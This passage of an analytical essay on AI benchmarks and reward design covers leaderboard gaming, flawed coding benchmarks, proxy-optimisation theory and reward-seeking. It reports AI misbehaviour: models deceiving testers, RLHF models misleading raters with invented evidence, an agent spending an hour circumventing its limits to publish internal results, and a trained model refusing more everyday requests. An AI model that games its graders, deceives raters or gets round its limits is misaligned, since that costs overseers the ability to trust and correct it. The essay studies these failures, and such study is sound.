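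By other measures the model had improved. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes it as better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the work is done. A dashboard that tracked only completed tasks would therefore have favoured the release. The improvement may be connected to the safety results, because a model that pushes past obstacles to finish a task will sometimes push past a limit the user meant to keep. Jain said the right balance is difficult to find.

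In April 2025, OpenAI had given good figures more weight than the testers' unease. This time it had measured the bad behaviour itself, and it stopped the launch because of the result. Deception, which the company had earlier tested mostly to track progress, was now one of the reasons for holding a model back. But OpenAI had strong reasons for caution regardless of what it had promised in 2025, because its agents had broken into outside systems that summer and it had just paused some training after another incident. It hasn't published the scores or the threshold that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, and most of what is known comes from Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal.

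Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI intends to keep the same base model, look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. If that reward comes from the tests that stopped the launch, or from close copies of them, the company will need new tests to judge the next version.

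## Public leaderboards and what developers train for

The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra were OpenAI's own, and the company could weigh the results against everything else it knew about the model. Developers don't have that control over public leaderboards. A high rank can bring press coverage, customers and investors, which gives developers a reason to train for it.

The best-known leaderboard for chatbots is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena. LMArena told visitors that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained" and which ones get released. The company benefits from making this claim, but some developers have acted as if it were true.

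### How votes become a rating

A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site calls this a battle. A simple count of wins would be unfair to models that met strong opponents, so a program fits one score per model with the Bradley–Terry formula. The calculation is the same as for a reward model, except that each score belongs to a whole model instead of a single response. On the usual scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

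P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64 per cent of battles, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52 per cent.

The formula can rank two models that were never compared directly, because it compares them through shared opponents. This works only if the prompts stay much the same. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of about 2 million battles, found that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1 per cent in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. It also found that 205 of the 243 public models had stopped getting battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's rating depends on the prompts users submitted while it was active. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

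### Picking the best of 27

Several of the auditors work at Cohere, which enters its own models and suspected that the site was showing them too rarely. The auditors found that the site let some developers enter unreleased models under anonymous labels, see the results privately and publish only the version they chose. They counted 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

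To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

When a developer picks the highest-rated of many variants, the winner's lead comes partly from luck and partly from real differences. Suppose the true arena ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10. The winner's measured rating will be about 45 points above the average variant's. About 9 of those points are luck and will disappear as new visitors vote. The other 36 reflect a real preference among arena visitors, whether for the variant's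 accuracy or for its chatty tone.

Much of the dispute has been about luck. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their paper puts it at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. An unsigned reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, reports negligible differences in a simulation of 50 identical variants, and objects that the published gain depends entirely on the variance Singh and colleagues assumed. Luck becomes small with enough votes per variant, but the reply's simulation leaves out the real differences between the variants developers enter.

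### Llama 4 and the new rules

In April 2025, an "experimental" version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers seen on the site. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so that people could judge for themselves. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The unmodified version later ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

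Meta had labelled the model experimental, and the main objection was that it differed from the model Meta released. If Meta had released the vote-optimised version, the ranking would have been accurate, and the public would have had a model that used emojis in the same way.

When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later that month, the site's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison was disappointed because a developer could still enter dozens of models and keep the winner, which encourages gaming. In the example with 27 variants, the operators' defence addresses the 9 points due to luck, as long as new votes keep coming in. Willison's objection also applies to the other 36 points, which give developers a reason to keep producing variants that suit arena voters.

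LMArena has since changed its rules. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it promised to disclose that every developer may test several variants, and to mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would also label the score provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. A developer with exactly ten variants would have avoided the label and, on the example's figures, still gained about 7 points from luck. A later policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has no such threshold and treats the score of any model tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, but it still allows private testing of several variants. The September 2025 version of LMArena's policy (LMArena, 2025) limits the leaderboard to generally available models, which should keep out anything like Meta's experimental version.

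The operators have also adopted style control, which estimates how much voters favour longer answers and formatting such as headings and lists, and removes that effect from the ratings. If a model leads a rival by 70 points and an estimated 40 of them come from longer answers, its style-controlled lead is 30 points. Padding answers therefore raises a model's rating less than it did before. But the correction covers only features that someone has chosen to measure, and flattery is harder to measure than formatting. It can also overcorrect, because some answers are longer for good reasons.

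### Training on arena data

Arena battles also supply developers with data. A developer that serves its own model to the site sees every prompt the model receives. Other developers could request 20 per cent of the data on their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all arena data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) received a combined 29.7 per cent.

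Old prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues tested how much arena data could help by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from arena battles. They evaluated the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts, with GPT-4o judging the answers against those of a Llama model of similar size. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

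| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while MMLU scores did not improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the arena, but MMLU is a poor test of conversational ability. A fairer check would use prompts from ordinary users who have never visited the arena. Some of the gain could also come from imitating stronger models, if the battle data contains their answers.

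The experiment shows what a developer could gain by training on arena data, but it isn't publicly known whether the large companies train on theirs. Singh and colleagues think it likely, given the value of a high rank. They add that a developer can benefit without training on the data directly, for instance by using it to decide how much weight to give other data sources.

### Preparing for the format of a test

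A developer can raise its score on a benchmark with fixed questions without seeing the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" for any practice that brings knowledge of a test's format or subject into training. Unlike contamination, this is not cheating in their view. Around the end of 2023, developers began to report mixing instructions and question-and-answer text into pre-training data, or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores.

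One study compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. With the same amount of pre-training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on the school mathematics test GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests.

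Newer models probably did better on MMLU because they were better at multiple-choice questions, not because they knew more. The researchers compared two formats for questions from ARC and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense. In one, the model's answer was whichever option it gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant lead. In the other, the options appeared as a lettered list, as in MMLU, and newer models led by 11 to 12 points. If newer models had simply memorised leaked questions, the format should not have mattered much.

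Equal practice also changed comparisons between developers. Qwen 1.5, whose pre-training data included instructions, had looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia. After the practice, none of the three families outperformed the others with the same amount of computation. By the researchers' measure, progress per unit of computation since November 2023 also shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size.

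A model's lead may still have been useful even if it disappears once other models practice too. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model some mathematics, which makes it more useful today to someone with a mathematics problem. The finding is more damaging for MMLU because few people ask chatbots multiple-choice questions.

### What developers do when they know the tasks

Truong, Wang and colleagues model this behaviour as a game between an evaluator and a developer in *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper from Stanford and Harvard. The evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society, weighted by how much each matters, but knows only some of those tasks. The developer wants only a high published score and may know tasks that the evaluator doesn't. The evaluator announces how it will choose the tasks to score, then the developer trains a model,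 and then the evaluator tests it.

There is a proof that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best result if the evaluator doesn't know every task. The proof uses a case where the set is missing one very important task, and the highest-scoring model does badly on it. This doesn't imply that every fixed benchmark leads to a poor model.

The proposed remedy is to draw the scored tasks at random and keep them secret until the model is finished. In the simplest version, the evaluator draws one task, and the developer does best by training for each task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely that task is.

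Suppose there are four equally important skills, A, B, C and D. A developer can give each a level between 0 and 1, as long as the squares of the levels add up to no more than 1. The evaluator has tests only for A and B.

| What the developer expects | Level of A and B | Level of C and D | Average over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published tests, A and B | 0.71 each | 0 each | 0.35 |
| A or B 40% likely each, C or D 10% each | 0.69 each | 0.17 each | 0.43 |
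| All four equally likely | 0.50 each | 0.50 each | 0.50 |

In the second and third rows, the developer trains for C and D although the evaluator can't test them. The method works here because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. If the developer correctly guessed that only A and B could be tested, it would train as it does in the first row.

Truong and colleagues also bound how much society can lose when the developer's expectations differ from what matters. The loss is at most

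4 × B × D

where B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to any task's score. D is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the table's second row D is 0.3, so the bound is 1.2 × B, although no loss can exceed B. The guarantee therefore means something only when D is below a quarter, that is, when the developer already has a fairly good idea of what matters.

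Secrecy also wears off. A score based on one task is too noisy for a leaderboard, so the evaluator has to draw k tasks each round, and the developer learns from them. In their model of repeated testing, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to

kt / (kt + N)

after t rounds, where N is the number of tasks in the universe. With 400 tasks and ten rounds, this fraction is 9 per cent if the evaluator reveals 4 tasks a round and 44 per cent if it reveals 32. The evaluator can recover by finding out what its tests miss, for example from users' complaints, and adding tasks to cover it. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind isn't enough, because the developer will still learn which kinds come up.

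Truong and colleagues ran simulations based on results from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and update rarely, which they say is how many benchmarks operate by default. They didn't observe real developers, and their simulated developer can't cheat, because the model assumes that a higher score on a task always means better performance on it. The model also mostly leaves out a drawback of private tests, which is that outsiders can't check them for errors.

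### When the test is wrong

Errors can be common even in a public test that many developers use. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from the history of open-source software projects. For each problem, the model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix that passes tests it can't see. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024, and developers then reported scores on it for nearly every leading model.

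OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). The rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 had trouble with. But even if the other 362 problems are all sound, 16.4 per cent of the benchmark is flawed. A model that wrote a good fix for every problem, without knowing any hidden details, might therefore score only about 84 per cent, slightly above the best score at the time, 80.9 per cent.

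One problem required a diagram tool to recognise a certain kind of annotation in the code. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem, so a correct fix under any other name failed. Another problem described one fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three faults.

A model can pass such tests if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them named the software version that had introduced a parameter the problem didn't mention. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

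In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. Over eight months, the best models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent.

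The best model's pass rate of 80.3 per cent equals about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers identified weak tests, which let incomplete work through, as the main defect in roughly 69 tasks. That leaves at least 36 tasks that the model passed despite some other defect, perhaps by luck, by predicting what the project's programmers would have done, or by reproducing their solution from its training data.

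The four defects that OpenAI describes would each teach a model something different if a developer trained on tasks like these.

| Defect | Effect on the score | What training would reward |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Sound fixes fail if their details differ from the original | Recalling or guessing the original code |
| Missing requirements in the prompt | Fixes that do only what the prompt asks fail | Adding things nobody asked for |
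| Tests that cover too little | Incomplete fixes pass | Stopping before the work is done |
| Misleading prompt | Following the prompt leads to failure | Ignoring the instructions |

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the annotation problem. Four are sound but fail because they use other function names, three are wrong, and one uses the remembered name and passes. A group-based update makes the passing attempt more likely and the other seven less likely, lowering the four sound fixes by the same amount as the three wrong ones.

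OpenAI's audits don't establish that anyone trained on these exact problems with their tests as the reward. But a developer that built its own training tasks from old bug fixes in the same way would probably have included similar defects. A developer that only used the scores to choose checkpoints would have favoured models that had memorised more from well-known projects.

### Whether the gains carry over

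Most tasks in both benchmarks are probably sound, and a model that can't program can rarely repair large amounts of real code. Defenders of benchmarks can fairly say that a shared target has directed much effort towards abilities people want. This defence depends on whether a higher score on one test predicts better results on tests the developer didn't target.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) cites several older image-recognition studies in which models' exact scores changed when the test data changed, but their rankings held up well. Similarly, most of the language model Olmo 3's improvement over its predecessor carried over to the held-out tests.

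Rankings of language models have been less consistent. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on about 76 per cent of model pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training questions before testing it. Average agreement rose to 0.76, or about 88 per cent of model pairs, and improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

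Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from how well each model had been prepared for each test. Models also have a more general ability that carries over from one test to another. After equal preparation, a single factor explained 86 per cent of the variation in scores. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and almost any reasonable test will rank the largest above the smallest. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so the result may not extend to long programming tasks or open conversation.

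The result gives developers a reason to invest in general ability, which should raise their models' scores on most tests, including ones that don't exist yet. But preparing for a particular test usually takes fewer resources, and gains from either count the same on the leaderboard. Giving every model the same fine-tuning can distinguish the two, but outsiders can do this only with models they can train, which excludes many of the proprietary models at the top of the rankings.

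## Failures that no score records

The checks described so far compare one measurement with another, such as a held-out test or a set of human labels. A model also has qualities that nobody measures, and training that raises its scores may improve, damage or not affect them. Economists studied the same problem in pay contracts long before language models existed.

### Paying only for what can be measured

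Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests. (In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating, which is much like reward hacking.)

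In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer benefits from all of them but can measure only some, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measure. Suppose a school can measure basic skills perfectly and thinking skills not at all, and teachers put some effort into thinking skills without extra pay. The best rate of pay for basic skills is then

rate = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is what the school gains from one more unit of effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for thinking skills. k is how much effort on thinking skills falls when effort on basic skills rises by one unit. In the table, B₁ and B₂ are both 1.

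| k | How the tasks interact | Best rate for basic skills |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Teaching one makes the other easier | 1.5 |
| 0 | No interaction | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | They compete for effort | 0.5 |
| 1 | They compete one for one | 0 |

In the last row, the school should pay nothing for test results, even though the test is perfectly accurate. When the test is noisy and teachers dislike risk, the best pay rate in the other rows also moves closer to zero.

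Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a builder working on someone's house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder gives no attention to the unmeasured part. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, doesn't mind how it is divided, and finds effort equally tiring on every task. The best contract is then a fixed fee, because any bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to put all their effort into that.

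The harm doesn't occur if the tasks support each other, as in the table's first row. An employer can also avoid it by giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure and another person the rest, and paying a bonus only to the first. Similarly, a developer could train one model heavily on test results and use another for work that tests don't cover, although most users want one assistant for everything.

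*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specifying an AI system's reward as a closely related problem. The comparison has limits, because a language model doesn't get tired and has no reason of its own to save effort. But answer length, training updates and the number of weights are all limited, so improving one quality can still make another worse. When the Olmo 3 team tried a training mixture heavy in mathematics and code, its model got worse at answering general questions. In other cases, improving one ability may improve another. There is no general value of k for language models, so developers have to find out case by case whether two abilities compete or help each other.

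### Splitting one unit of effort

Suppose a training run splits one unit of effort between a measured quality, which gets m, and an unmeasured quality, which gets u. The score is √m and the true value is √m + √u, so each extra bit of effort on a quality helps less than the one before.

| Effort on m | Effort on u | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
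| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score and the true value rise together until effort is evenly split. Moving from the even split to all effort on m raises the score from 0.71 to 1 but lowers true value from 1.41 to 1. The decline gets steeper along the way, and the last hundredth of effort adds only 0.005 to the score while lowering true value by 0.095. A team that checked its score against users' experience before the even split would have good evidence that the score works, but that evidence would stop applying after the split.

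General progress can hide the loss. If a better method doubles the total effort to 2 and all of it goes to m, both the score and the true value are 1.41. The score is twice what it was when one unit of effort was split evenly, but users are no better off.

### When the harm has no limit

In this example, the true value can't fall below 1 because u can't go below zero. If the true value were log m + log u, it would fall without limit as u approached zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the general conditions for unlimited harm.

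The paper describes the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources restrict which combinations are possible, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The person gives an AI system a proxy that leaves out at least one attribute, and the system maximizes it.

Their example is a program that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the program optimises only revenue and engagement. On the way, it may reach a point where all four are 5 and the total is 20. If diversity and well-being can't go below zero, the program ends with revenue and engagement at about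 7.1 each and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1, less than at the start.

The theorem needs two conditions for unlimited harm:

- However low a standard the person sets, the possible states that meet it lie within a bounded region. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough always leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on how bad an outcome we are asking about.

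When both hold, fully optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy leads to a state at least that bad, whichever attributes the person put in the proxy and however the system optimises it.

When the first condition fails, the harm is no longer guaranteed. Suppose there are two attributes, their sum can't exceed 10, and the person cares only about the sum. The system can then trade one attribute for the other forever without making the person worse off. The theorem also describes only where optimisation ends, not where the harm begins. A system with spare resources can still improve every attribute at once.

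Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes can avoid the harm. One is to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. The KL penalty is a crude version of this. The other is to update the proxy regularly so that it always contains the attributes the person currently cares about most. This works if the system changes the world slowly between updates and lowers an omitted attribute only when that helps the proxy.

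But updating works only if developers can see how the model does on every attribute. They can miss one because nobody thought to test for it, because their raters can't detect errors in it, or because it shows up only when people use the model for longer or in different ways than the tests cover.

### Code that passes its tests

Software gives unusually clear evidence about qualities that tests leave out, because people who know a project can read the code and judge it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent, which couldn't see the tests, passed them in 38 per cent of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points either way.

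METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions, and none was ready to merge into the project. The four that had passed the tests would each have taken a person about 26 minutes to fix. The original programmers had needed 1.3 hours on average to do a task from scratch, so the agent's work still saved time.

| Problem found by reviewers | Failed the tests (11 solutions) | Passed the tests (4 solutions) |
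|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the code worked, but it seemed to predict little about documentation or formatting. The last column covers only four solutions, so changing one judgment would move a figure there by 25 points.

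A larger study by METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five models had written for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of these patches. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they didn't know who had written each patch. They approved only 68 per cent of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to allow for this strictness. A model with a 34 per cent approval rate got an adjusted score of 50.

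Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 points lower than the test scores, compared with about 35 points lower without it. Some patches broke other parts of the project or didn't solve the reported problem, and many were badly written. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had almost the same number of passing patches in the sample, 61 and 60, so a developer choosing between them by test score would have missed that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

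METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark casts some doubt on this, though OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed. METR checked 27 problems and found only one where the tests had wrongly rejected a patch. Correcting for that error rate hardly changed the results.

The agents had one attempt each and could not respond to a reviewer, which a human programmer would normally do. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

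Neither study shows that training on tests made the code worse in other ways. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't score. In the larger study, the maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this result is weak. Among models that led the benchmark at their release, the difference was small and not significant. To find out how the test reward affects unmeasured quality, someone would have to train the same model with and without it and have maintainers review the code from both versions.

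### Errors that raters miss

Human reviewers can judge qualities that a test leaves out, but their approval depends on what they notice. Wen and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 per cent on the reading questions and 18 per cent on the programming problems.

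The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple checks people tried, though the researchers hadn't asked for either behavior. The models were weak by current standards and the raters were short of time, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

The arithmetic behind the result doesn't depend on how old the models are. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and raters approve 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60 per cent. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 55 per cent of them, overall approval rises to 72.5 per cent with no change in accuracy. To reach that rate through accuracy alone, the model would have to get 71 per cent of its answers right. The reward is the same either way,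 and for hard questions, sounding right may be much easier to learn than answering correctly.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't solve this, because most raters miss the same errors. Raters can miss non-technical errors too, as the higher ratings for sycophantic advice showed.

Giving raters more time, better tools or the correct answers should help, but experts are an imperfect standard. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. That disagreement was largely about how polished code should be, so it probably does less damage than an error that every rater misses.

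### Failures that appear in longer use

A model can also pass a fair test with careful graders and fail later, because people use it for longer than the test covered or for different purposes. In the GPT-4o episode, this happened with ChatGPT users who wanted deeply personal advice. It can also happen with agents that work for hours or days.

Test length matters even when a model's behaviour doesn't change over a session. Suppose an agent does something unacceptable once in every 10,000 steps. In a test of 20 steps, the chance of seeing it is 0.2 per cent. Across a suite of 200 such tests, the chance of seeing it at least once is 33 per cent. A single user's working session of 5,000 steps is more likely to produce it than the whole suite, with a 39 per cent chance.

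Running more short tests would catch this kind of failure unless it occurs only after many blocked attempts or after the model has lost track of an early instruction.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of this second kind. The company had let some staff use an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had also disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The company's existing evaluations had missed several kinds of unwanted behaviour in the model. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a way past its limits to publish results it had been told to share only inside the company.

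In another case, the model took a series of steps that could each look acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. Many safety checks apply to one action at a time, either blocking it or asking the user for permission, so they can work as intended at every step and still allow a bad outcome.

OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor checks the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious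 circumvention in the several weeks since.

OpenAI limited how much the model could do, watched what happened and added what it had missed to its evaluations, which is close to the remedy of updating the proxy. The account also supports the condition attached to that remedy, because only monitored use revealed the failures. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

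The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI gives no figures for the replay, which used the kind of incident that the safeguards were built to catch. The weeks of use without a serious problem are a better test, although a new kind of failure would be detected only if the same monitor noticed it. The most important claim in OpenAI's account is that improving the model's results on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, but OpenAI doesn't publish the data.

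### Rewarding good behaviour directly

OpenAI researchers found a case in which many qualities outside the reward improved, although the theory so far gives reasons to expect unmeasured qualities to suffer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and willingness to accept correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations to test each trait in twelve subject areas, such as medicine, law and engineering, along with criteria for a good response.

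The researchers replaced 5 per cent of the usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained for just as long on the usual data alone. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The more interesting results come from evaluations that others had built for other purposes.

| What the extra 5 per cent rewarded | Tested on | Improved | Improved significantly | Significantly worse |
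|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen traits in twelve subject areas | 53 outside evaluations | 44 | 30 | 3 |
| Good behaviour in health conversations only | 19 evaluations outside health | 17 | 14 | 1 |

In the health-only experiment, the model also cheated less on programming problems that had no honest solution. Its score for avoiding such cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, although the extra data contained no programming. A third model, whose extra data left out health and science, still improved on health evaluations.

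The most informative comparison was with a model trained on the same conversations as the first row but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The difference therefore came from the reward, so developers can't expect such gains from just any reward. Gains from rewarding code that runs may carry over much less.

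In terms of the teacher example, these traits helped one another. The result doesn't contradict Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorem applies once improving one attribute requires making another worse. The trained model also did better on science questions and software tasks, so it apparently hadn't reached that point.

Part of the improvement came from refusing more often. On the alignment evaluations (tests of behaviour such as deception and cheating), the refusal rate rose from 13 to 24 per cent. Refusing may well be right in these tests, but it isn't the same as giving a better answer. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only the cases where both models had answered, and found improvement on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average. Seven of those 20 tested the rewarded traits themselves. For the other 13, the average gain works out at 0.06, with almost no change on one test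 of deceptive reasoning and another of scheming.

The gains were also smaller on real conversations. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations drew on actual use of OpenAI's products. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 for the full set. The model may have behaved better on the artificial tests partly because it recognised them as tests, which Jagadeesh and colleagues don't rule out. Real conversations may also offer fewer chances to misbehave.

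The trained model was harder to push into bad behaviour. When a prompt told the models to give poor medical advice, the ordinary model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful advice. This is some evidence that the improvement holds in conditions the reward didn't cover.

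The study can't directly show what happened to qualities that its 53 evaluations don't measure. The improvements it found may not extend to them, because the evaluations cover what safety and health researchers already care about, and many are closely related to the fifteen rewarded traits. Humour, or patience with a confused beginner, might respond differently.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also measured how strongly such qualities correlate. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment evaluations, the average correlation between two evaluations was 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. That correlation is higher than chance would produce, so the evaluations have something in common, but a model's rank on one poorly predicts its rank on another.

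One side effect was that the model refused 2.7 per cent of requests in everyday conversations, up from 1.5 per cent. The researchers found this because they had thought to test for it, and it wouldn't have shown up in the average gain on the 53 evaluations.

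## Whether the model comes to aim at the score

OpenAI's model trained on fifteen good traits did better on most outside tests, but it may have recognised some of them as tests. Developers want a model to behave well because it follows their intentions, but it might instead behave well because it expects a grader to reward it. These two reasons are hard to tell apart during training.

### Three policies that earn the same reward

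In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known experiment with a simple video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin. The researchers couldn't tell this from its training scores, because running right always led to the coin.

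Another policy, working out what the scoring program rewards and doing that, would have scored just as well. The table shows when the three policies lead to different behavior. In its last column, the coin is on the right as usual, but the agent believes that the scorer now rewards touching the left-hand wall.

| Policy | Coin on the right, as in training | Coin moved to the left | New belief about the scorer |
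|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Run right | Gets the coin | Misses the coin | Gets the coin |
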